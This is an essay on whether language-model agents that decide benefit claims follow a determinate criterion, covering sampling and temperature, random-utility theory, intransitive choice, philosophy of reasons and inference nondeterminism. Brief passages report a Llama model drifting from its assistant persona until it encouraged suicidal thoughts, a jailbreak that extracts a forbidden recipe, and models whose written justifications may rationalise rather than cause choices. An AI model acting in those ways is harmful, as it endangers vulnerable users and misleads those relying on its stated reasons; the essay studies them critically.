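# Whether a language-model agent has a determinate decision criterion, and what that means for legal review

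## What a decision criterion is and why legal review looks for one

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes, for each word in its vocabulary, how likely that word is to come next. Public bodies and firms have begun to use such models to make or recommend decisions about people. An agent consists of the model, its prompt (the text that goes into it), its settings and any tools it can call. An agent can decide the same case differently when it is run again, or when the wording changes in a way that has no legal significance. This is a problem for legal review, because a court that reviews an official decision asks for the reason behind it and normally expects that reason to come from a rule that the decision-maker applied to the facts.

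In an invented case, a council uses an agent to decide housing benefit claims, and no official checks the decisions before they go out. By law, a tenant qualifies if the flat is her home, and a temporary absence does not change this. One claimant spent eleven weeks away nursing her mother and then came back. The agent runs once on her file and refuses the claim. Somebody at the council later gives the agent the same file 100 times in the same words (wording A), and it grants the claim 60 times. They then give it the file 100 times in wording B, which has the same legal meaning but mentions her return before the absence instead of after it, and the agent grants the claim 40 times.

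Agencies mostly stop short of this, at least in what they announce. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that picks benefit claims for review, but it promises that staff will always make the actual decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Nevada has gone further. AP (2026) reported in March that the state's employment agency was rolling out a Google-run tool to process unemployment benefit appeals, after a delay caused by disappointing accuracy. Florida's lawmakers included a system for checking food-aid eligibility in the 2027 budget, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Their interest is easy to understand, because US agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, *Evaluating Generative AI in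 Benefits Administration*, 2026).

Officials know about the variation, too. The chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration called agents "nondeterministic" in a talk covered by MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*, and he wanted agencies to keep sampling the agents' output after launch. *Street-Level AI* (2025) measured the variation in a task close to the housing case when it had two small open models rank homeless households by vulnerability. The correlation between rankings from independent runs of the same model ranged from near zero to moderate. Those models are small and old, so the result is weak evidence of how large the problem is in current ones.

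### How a language model produces a decision

The council's prompt contains its instructions, the legal rule and the claimant's file. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), the text so far is "The study found that", and a model might give 8 percent to "participants" and 6 percent to "women", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. The model computes new probabilities from the longer text, and this repeats until the program draws an end marker.

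A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a word other than the most probable one. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of three words. At temperature 1, the model's scores after "The dog chased" translate into probabilities of 66 percent for "cat", 24 percent for "ball" and 10 percent for "car". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "cat" to about 86 percent (the paper has 90, but its own scores give 86), and raising it to 2 lowers "cat" to about 50 percent. At temperature zero the program always picks the most probable word, so in principle the same input always yields the same output.

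If the council set the temperature to zero, the agent's answers would no longer vary between runs, but they could depend entirely on the order of two sentences. Suppose the agent answers with the single word "grant" or "refuse", and "grant" has a probability of 60 percent under wording A and 40 percent under wording B, which differs only in the order of two sentences. At temperature zero, the agent would grant every time under A and refuse every time under B.

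Most agents write more than one word, and they can write out their reasoning before they answer. Hundreds of random draws then come before the answer, and each drawn word becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. A run that happens to write early on that eleven weeks "is a considerable period" may therefore end in a refusal. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) reports an experiment in which these draws made the outcomes less varied. Foster told models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability, such as one third, and the other letter with the remaining probability. Two models that reasoned first, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, chose the likelier letter in all 3,840 of their replies where the two probabilities were unequal.

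That task had no facts to weigh, so it does not predict how a benefits agent would behave. But it does rule out one reading of the housing figures. A model that grants 60 times in 100 need not have adopted a policy of granting 60 percent of such claims. Models given exactly this kind of instruction fail to carry it out unless they have an outside source of random numbers. The percentage results from randomly drawing each word of the output, and the agent need not represent it anywhere.

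### Runs, rates and irrelevant changes

A run is one complete execution of the agent on one input. The output distribution gives the probability of each possible outcome for that input. If the agent reasons before it answers, calculating these probabilities directly is impractical, because it would require adding up the probabilities of every text the agent might have written. The council has to estimate them by running the agent repeatedly. The decision rate is the share of runs in which the agent reaches a stated outcome, here 60 grants in 100 runs.

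With 100 runs, the usual margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the agent's real chance of granting under wording A could be from 50 to 70 percent. Luck is still a poor explanation for the 20-point gap between the wordings, because a gap that large would turn up less than once in a hundred such comparisons if the chance of a grant were the same under both. The claimant can learn almost nothing about either rate from her own single run.

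Rewriting her file from wording A to wording B is an irrelevant change, meaning a change of input that should not affect the outcome under the governing law. Swapping two sentences or naming the landlord before the tenant is irrelevant, but changing eleven weeks to thirty is not. Replacing "nursing her mother" with "staying with her mother" is harder to classify, because the purpose of an absence may affect whether it counts as temporary. An experimenter who treats the two phrases as synonyms is making a legal judgment without noticing it.

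An output distribution belongs to one exact input, so pooling results from different inputs can badly mislead. If the council pooled its 200 runs, it would find 100 grants, but that 50 percent rate would not describe the agent under either wording. Foster reports a more extreme case from a two-player game in which each player picks one of two actions. When the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either action, Gemma 4, reasoning before it answered, chose the action listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so the model chose each action half the time overall. Someone who saw only those totals would think the model chose at random, though its choice always followed the listing order.

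### The criterion, and three things people call the reason

A decision criterion is a rule that determines the outcome of a case from its relevant facts. An example is "Grant if the tenant means to return and stays away less than thirteen weeks." Such a rule gives the same outcome for the same facts in every run, however the file is worded. No such rule reproduces the council's 200 runs, because the outcomes differed even though the relevant facts were the same. The agent might still be following a criterion imperfectly, as a tired official does.

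Even if the agent had granted the claim all 200 times, its decisions would have fit both the thirteen-week rule and "grant when, and only when, the tenant was away caring for a relative". Distinguishing the two rules requires other files, such as one involving a two-week holiday or a fifteen-week stay with a sick parent. A criterion is determinate if the agent's behaviour, across repeated runs and irrelevant changes, singles it out from rival criteria.

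When the claimant asks for "the reason", she could mean any of three things. The governing rule is the law that applies to her claim, whether or not anybody applied it. Here, the flat must be her home, and temporary absences don't count against her. The stated reason is the justification given in her decision letter, that eleven weeks is too long to be temporary. The operative reason is the consideration that made the difference to the decision, and it is the one in doubt when an agent's behaviour varies.

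The ordinary way to find an operative reason is to change one thing and see whether the outcome changes. If the agent would have granted the claim after an absence of three weeks, the length of the absence looks operative. If it would have granted the claim with two sentences swapped, their order looks operative. But the agent also grants this same file, word for word, in 60 runs out of 100, and those runs differ from the claimant's refusal only in the random draws. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a study of how language models pick up causal structure from text, argues that where a model's output is a probability distribution, a difference-maker is something that changes the distribution. This suggests a way to keep the test. Length of absence would be operative if cutting it to three weeks moved the grant rate from 60 percent to, say, 95. That is sensible to measure, but it describes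 the agent's tendency over many runs, and the claimant wants to know about the single run that refused the claim.

The legal scholar Pesch (2025) concludes in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)* that the reasons stated in a model's decision letter always differ from the reasons for which the model produced the decision. A model drafts word by word from statistical associations, so even a lawful refusal of a building permit might rest on the applicant's name or street. This shows that the letter is weak evidence of what drove the outcome, but not that the stated reasons are never the actual ones. If an agent reliably refused requests for long absences and gave their length as the reason, that reason would be accurate.

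Foster's transcripts show how hard this is to judge from text. In a version of the game where the sound strategy is to randomise, several models worked this out in the sampled replies but then argued for a single action. They justified one action by its larger share in the ideal mix and the other by the players' joint earnings. The models wrote their reasoning before they answered, so the justification may have produced the choice, but a reader can't tell from the replies whether it did or whether it rationalised a choice that was already likely.

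In practice, there are two ways around the problem, but neither is available in the invented case. Pesch argues that an official who checks a draft and signs it can adopt its reasons, and then nobody needs to know how the model arrived at them. The council has no such official. Alternatively, the prompt may contain the criterion. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher 2026) describes a May 2026 ruling by a US federal court that officials who had used ChatGPT to select research grants for cancellation had themselves defined the operative criterion in the question they typed. The council's prompt only repeats the law, which leaves the meaning of "temporary" open.

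### What a reviewing court does with a reason

According to *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025), a public body in most legal systems must link the legal ground of its decision to the relevant facts, so that the citizen can understand and contest it. A court reviewing the decision then uses the reason given in several ways.

A reviewing court checks whether the reason for a decision is lawful, which is a different question from whether the court would have reached the same result. The governing rule may allow the reason "eleven weeks is too long", but it does not allow "the claimant has a foreign surname". *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) explains that on hard questions the law may leave either answer defensible and entrust the choice to the decision-maker's own judgment, which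 should respond to the parties' arguments without merely repeating the better advocate's. If "temporary" is such a question, none of the 60 grants or 40 refusals under wording A contains a mistake, and each could stand if it were the agent's only decision.

The court also wants the reason on which the authority acted. In administrative law, courts look to the grounds at the time of the decision and distrust later justifications, a principle that Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, builds into a standard for decision records. The agent wrote the refusal letter along with the decision, so the letter is not a later justification, but it may still be false. Brandes devised mechanical checks for whether a record is complete and consistent, and concedes that a false record passes all of them, so its truth has to be established from outside the record. A full log of the run would help less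 than it seems to, because it would show how the words of the letter were produced, and lawyers, as Brandes notes, distinguish an account of how a decision arose from the reasons why it was made.

Equal treatment also requires the authority to decide like cases alike unless it can justify the difference. Pesch infers that a model that both grants and denies a building permit on the same file will probably also decide similar files differently, and that this could make its decisions unlawful. To challenge a human official's decision on this ground, a claimant has to find another person whose circumstances match hers, and the authority can usually point to some difference between them. The housing claimant could get an exact match by having her own file run through the model again, but nothing in her letter would lead her to ask for that.

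Now suppose that the agent has no criterion behind its decisions, only the distribution. The court can still read the letter and ask whether the law permits the ground it gives. It is much less clear what the court should compare the letter with to find out whether the council acted on that ground. It is also not obvious whether deciding every claim by the same 60 percent chance treats like claims alike or treats none of them properly.

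## When varying decisions can still follow one criterion

An agent whose answers vary may still have a criterion. People also answer the same question differently at different times, and since the 1920s psychologists have explained this with models that combine a stable standard with random variation. Economists later used these models to predict which jobs people take or how they travel to the shops. Almost the same mathematics applies to the council's agent, because a language model picks its next word by a rule from the same family.

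### A stable standard plus noise

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person comparing two things gives each a score, that the scores fluctuate at random around fixed averages, and that the person picks whichever scores higher at that moment. McFadden's survey *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) calls this a random utility model ("utility" is the economists' word for the score). A human official might, on average, score granting the housing claim slightly higher than refusing it. If the fluctuations are large compared with that gap, he will refuse the claim on many days, even though his standard does not change.

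Duncan Luce reached a similar model in 1959 by assuming that the odds between two options stay the same when a third becomes available. Each option then has a fixed weight, and the person chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. If "grant" weighs 3 and "refuse" weighs 2, the official grants 60 percent of the time. If the council then lets him refer claims to a panel, and "refer" weighs 5, he grants 30 percent and refuses 20 percent, so the odds are still three to two. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, showed that for any set of Luce weights, some random utility model gives the same choice probabilities. McFadden adds that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, that distribution must be the one statisticians now usually call the Gumbel distribution.

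A language model drawing a word follows Luce's rule exactly, giving each word a weight of exp(score/temperature). Adding Gumbel noise to every score and taking the highest would produce the same probabilities, with the temperature setting the size of the noise. So for an agent that answers in one word, "a stable standard plus noise" is literally true of the program. But the standard is only a set of scores for the words that might follow one exact text, which is much less than a rule about absences.

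Luce's assumption is known to give implausible predictions when some options are near-duplicates, which matters to anyone who writes an agent's prompt. McFadden's example is people who are indifferent between a bicycle and a pony, and so pick each half the time. If a second bicycle in another colour is added, Luce's rule predicts that the pony's share drops to a third, although the new bicycle gives nobody a reason to give up the pony. Similarly, if the council's prompt offered two kinds of refusal, "absence too long" and "no longer her home", the predicted grant rate on an evenly balanced claim could fall from a half to a third. A real agent's grant rate might not fall this way, because adding an option changes the input and can shift every score.

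PrefGraph's *Stochastic Choice*, the manual of a program for testing choice data, lists a weaker condition that every random utility model must satisfy: adding an option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. If the agent granted more claims when it could also refer them to a panel, no stable set of scores could explain its decisions, whatever random noise was added to the scores.

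The result in McFadden's survey that matters most for legal review is that one person whose scores fluctuate has the same choice probabilities as a population of people with different but fixed scores, from which an experimenter draws a new member for each decision. If 100 decisions on the same file produce 60 grants, they could therefore come from one official whose scores fluctuate or from 100 officials with fixed scores, 60 of whom would always grant. A reviewer cannot distinguish these cases by resubmitting the file, however many times.

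### How temperature moves the variation

If the agent answers only "grant" or "refuse", Luce's rule reduces to

P(grant) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T))

where T is the temperature and m is the margin, the model's score for "grant" minus its score for "refuse". Suppose that m is 0.4 under wording A and −0.4 under wording B. At temperature 1 this gives the council's grant rates of about 60 and 40 percent.

Splitting the variance into two parts shows how much of it comes from the wording. If a grant counts as 1, a refusal counts as 0, and half of the claims arrive in each wording, the overall grant rate is 50 percent at every temperature, so the total variance is always 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. At temperature 1, the variance within each wording, where identical files get different answers, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The remaining 0.01 is the variance between the wordings, because each wording's grant rate is 0.1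 away from the overall rate, and 0.1 squared is 0.01.

| Temperature | Grant rate, wording A | Grant rate, wording B | Variance within wordings | Variance between wordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.105 | 0.145 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The margins are the same in every row. At temperature 1, anyone who reruns a file a few times will notice that the agent's answer changes. Near zero, the answer varies only with the wording, apart from small differences that hardware can cause, so rerunning the same file won't expose the variation. The council could then truthfully tell a court that its agent always gives the same answer to the same file. A majority vote has much the same effect. If the council ran each file 101 times at temperature 1 and went with the majority, about 98 percent of claims in wording A would succeed,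 and about 2 percent of those in wording B.

This happens only if the wordings put the margin on opposite sides of zero. If m were 0.4 under wording A and 0.1 under wording B, lowering the temperature would make the agent grant the claim under both, and both kinds of variation would disappear. The danger is in close cases, which are the ones most likely to reach a court.

In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) found the same shift in real models. They had models choose the better of two answers to a question, using 40 questions, 48 rewordings of the instructions and both orders of the answers. When they lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0, the chance that two calls with the same prompt would disagree fell from 0.35 to 0.006, while the part of the disagreement that came from the wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. Both measures are on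 a scale equal to twice the variance used above. Gemma 4 31B changed in the same direction but by less, and the rise in both models held up on 320 new questions and, separately, on 24 new prompts. These are fairly small open models that answered without reasoning first, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in the strongest current models.

Single answers from Qwen to differently worded prompts agreed 57 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 71 percent at temperature 0. The usual test would have counted this as an improvement, but agreement rose because there was less random noise to make the answers differ. Noise also inflates estimates from small samples. With only four runs of each wording, it would add about 0.03 to the council's estimate of the variance between wordings, when the true figure is 0.01. Feng and colleagues correct for this by measuring how often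 separate runs of the same prompt agree, which shows how much of the apparent wording effect is noise. Without the correction, their estimate for Qwen was the same at both temperatures and missed the nearly fivefold rise in the wording effect.

When an agent reasons before answering, the formula covers only the sampling of the final answer. The margin at that point depends on the reasoning text, which differs from run to run. When Feng and colleagues let Gemma reason, disagreement between repeated calls rose from 0.013 to 0.093 on a set of 32 questions. In Foster's letter-choosing task, however, models almost stopped varying when they reasoned, so reasoning does not consistently increase or reduce variation.

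### Patterns that a ranking cannot produce

Suppose the council also uses its agent to decide which of two households should get a vacant flat. If the agent had one fixed ranking of households and made random errors, but still picked the higher-ranked household of any pair more than half the time, its choices would satisfy a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. This means that if it picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, it also picks X over Z at least half the time.

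Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that an ordinary rule can break this condition. Applied to housing, the rule picks the household with the greater medical need if their need grades differ by more than one point, and otherwise the one that has waited longer. Household X has a need grade of 2 and has waited six years, Y has a grade of 3 and has waited four, and Z has a grade of 4 and has waited two. X beats Y and Y beats Z on waiting time, but Z beats X on need.

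Tversky then looked for this pattern in people. He offered students pairs from five gambles, in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He screened 18 students, kept the eight who seemed prone to cycles, and had each of them choose between every pair 20 times. Six of the eight violated the condition, five of them by a statistically significant amount. One student usually chose the larger prize between neighboring gambles (75, 80, 95 and 100 percent of the time), but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 25 percent of the time.

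Choices that form such a cycle can't come from a ranking, but they can still follow one criterion. An official can state the need-then-waiting rule in a sentence, and the rule always gives the same outcome for any two households. It fails only when three households compete for one flat. A court might well call the rule irrational, but it could easily name the reason for any one comparison.

Even a cycle in someone's choices does not prove that they lack a ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a doctoral student who offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places each time they meet. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She always chooses the place closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a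 different building on each of three days. Her rule never changes, and on any given day it ranks all three places without a cycle. The cycle appears only when her choices from different days are combined.

A mixture of rankings like hers must satisfy a different condition: P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) cannot exceed 1. If X beats Y on 90 percent of occasions and Y beats Z on 90 percent, both happen on at least 80 percent of occasions, and X must also beat Z on those. A second adviser in the example chooses X over Z only 70 percent of the time, so his choices cannot come from a mixture of rankings, although they satisfy Tversky's condition. Tversky's student also violates this condition. He always picked the $4.25 gamble over the $4.00 one and picked the $5.00 gamble over the $4.25 one 60 percent of the time, so he should have picked the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one at least 60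 percent of the time, but he did so only 25 percent of the time.

Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and found that this student was the only one of the eight who violated the condition significantly. When they repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, only one did. Most choices that look intransitive may therefore come from people who move between several rankings.

The adviser's varying decisions are reassuring because a fact that the student hadn't recorded explains them. When an agent's decisions vary across repeated runs on an identical file, there is no such fact to explain the difference. If the agent uses a strict criterion in some runs and a lenient one in others, which one a claimant gets depends on the random draws, not on anything about her case.

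### Four structures behind the same grant rate

The housing claim's grant rate of 60 percent could come from a single criterion applied with noise. Suppose the agent applies the thirteen-week rule, with a margin of 0.2 for every week below thirteen. A claim with an eleven-week absence then has a margin of 0.4 and succeeds 60 percent of the time. With a five-week absence it succeeds 83 percent of the time, and with a twenty-one-week absence, 17 percent. To test this, the council would vary the length of the absence and look for a smooth decline in the grant rate that crosses 50 percent at thirteen weeks in every wording.

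Its existing runs count against the simple version. If the slope were the same, a grant rate of 40 percent under wording B would put the crossing at nine weeks, so moving one sentence would have the same effect as four more weeks away. Reporting wording effects in weeks would be useful because a court can judge the importance of four weeks but not of a 0.8 change in a margin.

Alternatively, the agent may mix criteria. If it used a limit of thirteen weeks in 60 percent of runs and ten weeks in the rest, an eleven-week absence would again succeed 60 percent of the time. But the grant rate would fall in steps. Every absence under ten weeks would succeed, those between ten and thirteen weeks would succeed 60 percent of the time, and longer ones never would. The council could also put two files in one run, with absences of eleven and twelve weeks. An agent that mixed these criteria would grant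 both or refuse both, whereas one with independent noise would grant only one in 48 percent of runs if each file had a 60 percent chance. This second test is weaker because the agent can see its first answer when it writes the second and may repeat it.

A third possibility is that the agent follows one rule that includes an irrelevant feature. Near temperature zero, the council's agent fits the rule "grant if the file mentions her return last" perfectly. This rule isn't a decision criterion in the sense used here, because it depends on something besides the relevant facts, but it makes the agent's decisions entirely predictable. A reviewer can test for such a rule by changing the order of the facts in many files without changing the facts themselves. If most of the decisions shift in the same direction, order is part of the rule. Feng and colleagues found an example when they combined four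 votes from Qwen, two in each order of the answers. In 905 of the 929 even splits at temperature zero, Qwen had chosen the first-listed answer all four times.

Finally, the agent may have no stable ordering of cases. A shorter absence might then help a claimant under one wording and hurt her under another, and switching two sentences might help her but hurt the next claimant. The council would check for this by finding the rule that best fits half of its files and using it to predict the outcomes of the other half. If the rule predicts no better than a guess based on the overall grant rate, it describes only the files it was fitted to.

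A failed prediction is still weak evidence that no rule exists, since the right rule may be more complicated than those the council tried. Counting inconsistencies doesn't show whether a rule exists either. In the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, the sets of choices that were statistically compatible with a mixture of rankings contained from 0 to 55 cycles.

### Whether a pattern of behaviour fixes a reason

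Even if the tests favour the thirteen-week rule, the agent may not follow that rule but merely behave as if it did. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this problem about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who now answers that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both operations. Kripke argues that her disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle which one she meant, because her dispositions are finite and include dispositions to make mistakes. They determine what she would say, but not what she ought to say to follow her own rule.

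The first complaint is weaker for a language model, because the model's parameters fix a probability for every possible answer to every file that fits into its input, and anyone with access can run the files. But the complaint about mistakes applies in full. When the agent refuses the eleven-week claim in 40 runs out of 100, the same 40 refusals are errors if it follows the thirteen-week rule, but not if it follows "treat eleven weeks as a borderline case that can go either way".

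Since Kripke's problem applies to human officials too, it can't show that agents in particular lack reasons. Courts ascribe reasons to officials anyway, and Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett offer an account of what could justify this. Davidson held that anyone working out a stranger's beliefs and desires from behaviour must assume that the stranger is mostly rational and mostly right, an assumption known as the principle of charity. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them reliably predicts what it will do. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) take up this view, called interpretationism, for language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* On their account, beliefs and desires are patterns in a system's behaviour as a whole and need not match any item inside it. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have since used the same approach to ask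 what ChatGPT wants.

An interpretationist can dismiss "quus" because it makes the person stranger without predicting her behaviour any better. But if two interpretations fit all of an agent's behaviour equally well, there is no further fact about which one is right. Davidson thought this harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. In law it can matter a great deal, because one interpretation might be lawful ("too long away") and the other not ("has family abroad"). Running new files through the agent would usually separate the two, so a council's failure to do this is a bigger problem in practice than deep indeterminacy.

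There is a good argument for ascribing reasons even to an agent whose choices shift, because interpretation has never required perfect regularity. If the grant rate falls steadily as absences get longer, over hundreds of files and most wordings, someone who says the agent refuses claims because of long absences will predict its behaviour better than someone who knows only its overall grant rate. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) observes that if a human produced texts like those that models produce, we would assume the person was acting on beliefs and desires, and he asks whether the same goes for models. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also favour evidence from behaviour. They argue that current methods of looking for beliefs and intentions inside a model are too fragile to settle the matter, so waiting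 for a reading of the model's inner states might delay a court for a long time.

The behaviour may, however, be too disorganised to support any interpretation. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that models have internal representations of the world, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Regenwetter and colleagues, writing about human choice, accept a fixed preference plus errors as an explanation of very consistent behaviour, but find a theory unsatisfying if it has to allow error rates close to 50 percent. The thirteen-week interpretation has to allow an error rate of 40 percent on the claimant's own file under wording A and 60 percent under wording B.

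Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have these intentions. If they are right, the sentence "eleven weeks is too long" means nothing when the model produces it, so it expresses no reason of the model's. This would not settle the case, because the council sends the letter as its own decision and a court can hold the council to the ordinary meaning of the words.

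The harder problem for interpretationism is the single run in which the agent refused the claim. On the thirteen-week interpretation, that refusal was a slip, so it has no justifying reason, and the sentence in her letter contradicts the agent's own criterion. Davidson himself argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that someone can have a reason for an act and perform the act without doing it for that reason. Good evidence of a tendency can justify ascribing a general reason to the agent, but in a case as close as this one, it can't establish that the reason made the difference in her run.

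### Whether the reasons belong to the model or to a character

Some researchers would say that the reasons the council is looking for belong to a character the model plays, rather than to the model itself. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a model learns to play many characters by learning to predict text, and further training then teaches it to play one in particular, a helpful AI assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example on its Alignment Science blog from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the further training. The model continued a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, and David writes a lukewarm one. Anthropic argues that the model could not have written this without modelling what David wanted, yet nobody would ascribe David's ambition to the model. By analogy, the council's prompt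 creates a fictional benefits officer, and the officer, rather than the model, thinks that eleven weeks is too long.

This would explain how the letter can make sense in every run although the outcomes differ. The model would be writing the character of a lenient officer in 60 runs and a strict one in 40. But that is a mixture of criteria, so the earlier tests apply. Changes of character would explain the variation poorly if the grant rate declined smoothly with the length of the absence and the agent decided two files in the same run independently.

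There is some evidence that a model's character can change without anyone intending it. *The Assistant Axis* describes a conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress and drifted away from the assistant character until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers countered the drift by keeping one measure of the model's internal activity within a set range. A benefits decision is a single short task with no distressed user to respond to, and Llama 3.3 is now an old model, so the example does not show that a model's character changes between runs on the same housing file.

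*Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes a character's preferences from whatever drives the model to play characters. A prompt that tricks a model into giving out a forbidden recipe may replace one character with another without changing that drive. The supplement also offers a guess that the models of mid-2025 had "a giant context-dependent tangle of mechanisms" rather than anything that deserved to be called "the preferences". Those models are now more than a year old.

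Even if the character view is right, it is of limited use to a court. The claim that David wrote a lukewarm reference out of ambition is true only because the story says so, and there is nothing outside the story to check it against. If the officer's reasons are likewise whatever the letter says they are, the stated reason is true by definition, and the court still does not know what made the difference to the decision. The character would explain more if changing it changed the outcomes. The council could test this by adding a sentence to the prompt that makes the officer stricter or more lenient, then measuring how much the grant rate on the same file changes. Because the council writes the prompt, it could run this test before the agent decides any real claims.

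## Asking the same question again

The simplest way to test an agent is to give it the same file again and change nothing. Researchers have tried this with legal disputes, exam questions and grading tasks, and some answers changed even at temperature zero.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Above temperature zero, the random draws are enough to explain why the same question can get different answers, because two runs that draw different words early on can reason to opposite outcomes. The draws come from a random number generator that starts from a number called the seed, so using the same seed repeats the draws.

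Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws, but the model's scores can still differ slightly between runs, because computers round and the order in which they add numbers can change the result. A computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and stores 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it stores as 1,010. A large model performs billions of additions for every word.

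*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, found that the order of additions changes mainly because of other people's requests. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and it splits up the additions differently for different batch sizes. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would produce the same output. But no user controls what the others send, so a claimant's outcome could depend on how busy the server was when the council submitted her file.

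Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All the runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Rounding can change a word only if the two best candidates are nearly tied, but an agent that writes a thousand words of reasoning before it answers gives rounding a thousand more chances to do so than one that answers in a single word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips also change the output. In models that reason first, small rounding differences near the start can grow into different chains of thought and change how often the model is right.

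The model may also change without the user knowing. Providers often let customers request "the latest version", and the provider decides which model answers. In the main experiments of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the requests went to "jev-latest", and nobody logged which version replied. In *The Lawyer That Never Thinks*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) asked six models the same questions twelve times over 30 days. When asked how likely a person is to have a disease after a positive test, Llama answered 85 percent on one attempt and 5 percent on the next. The right answer was about 3 percent. Alsagheer and colleagues could not tell whether such changes came from sampling or from model updates.

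The software between a customer and a model can hide the settings the model runs with. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes grading experiments run through a service that chose the temperature and seed itself and did not report them. When the researchers repeated identical prompts after the request format had changed, scores changed on 7 of 1,152 items for GPT-5.5 and on 12 for Claude Opus 4.5. Those numbers are small, but an authority using such a service could not tell a court what settings its agent had used.

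### What it would cost to remove the variation

The council can easily remove the variation caused by sampling if the provider lets customers set the temperature or the seed. It could also stop its agent from reasoning before it answers, so that there would be no chain of thought to differ between runs. But the refusal letter would then have to give reasons that the agent had not worked out before deciding.

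Dealing with rounding takes more computing time. Thinking Machines Lab wrote replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and with these all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard routines, 55 seconds with the first version of the new ones and 42 seconds with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, built on this work.

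The slowdown is hardest to justify on a server that many customers share. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which one request that needed a reproducible answer was batched with ten that did not. The whole batch had to use the slower routines, and its output fell by 56 percent. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74 percent and proposes a method with less overhead, based on padding batches. Replacing the routines may not be enough. Servers also reuse stored calculations and split long prompts into pieces, and *Vosti* (2026) argues that these steps have to be consistent too. Still, a benefits decision does not have to arrive within a second, and a council that ran its own model could probably accept twice the computing time.

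To guard against updates, somebody has to keep the old model. A council can store an open model on its own machines, but the provider decides how long a hosted model stays available. Ayyagari (*Pinned and Still Unstable*, 2026) had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study. A court that hears a challenge a year after the decision could easily find that nobody can run the agent any more.

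### Hard legal questions, twenty times each

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether language models answer the same question consistently, using 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. They excluded very short decisions because these tend to be decided on procedure, very long ones because they are hard to summarise, and cases that depended on a particular state's law.

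OpenAI's o1 turned each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side. Its instructions were to make the two sides equally strong and give no hint of who had won. It also changed the names, because the models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. Each question ended with an instruction to think step by step about which party should prevail.

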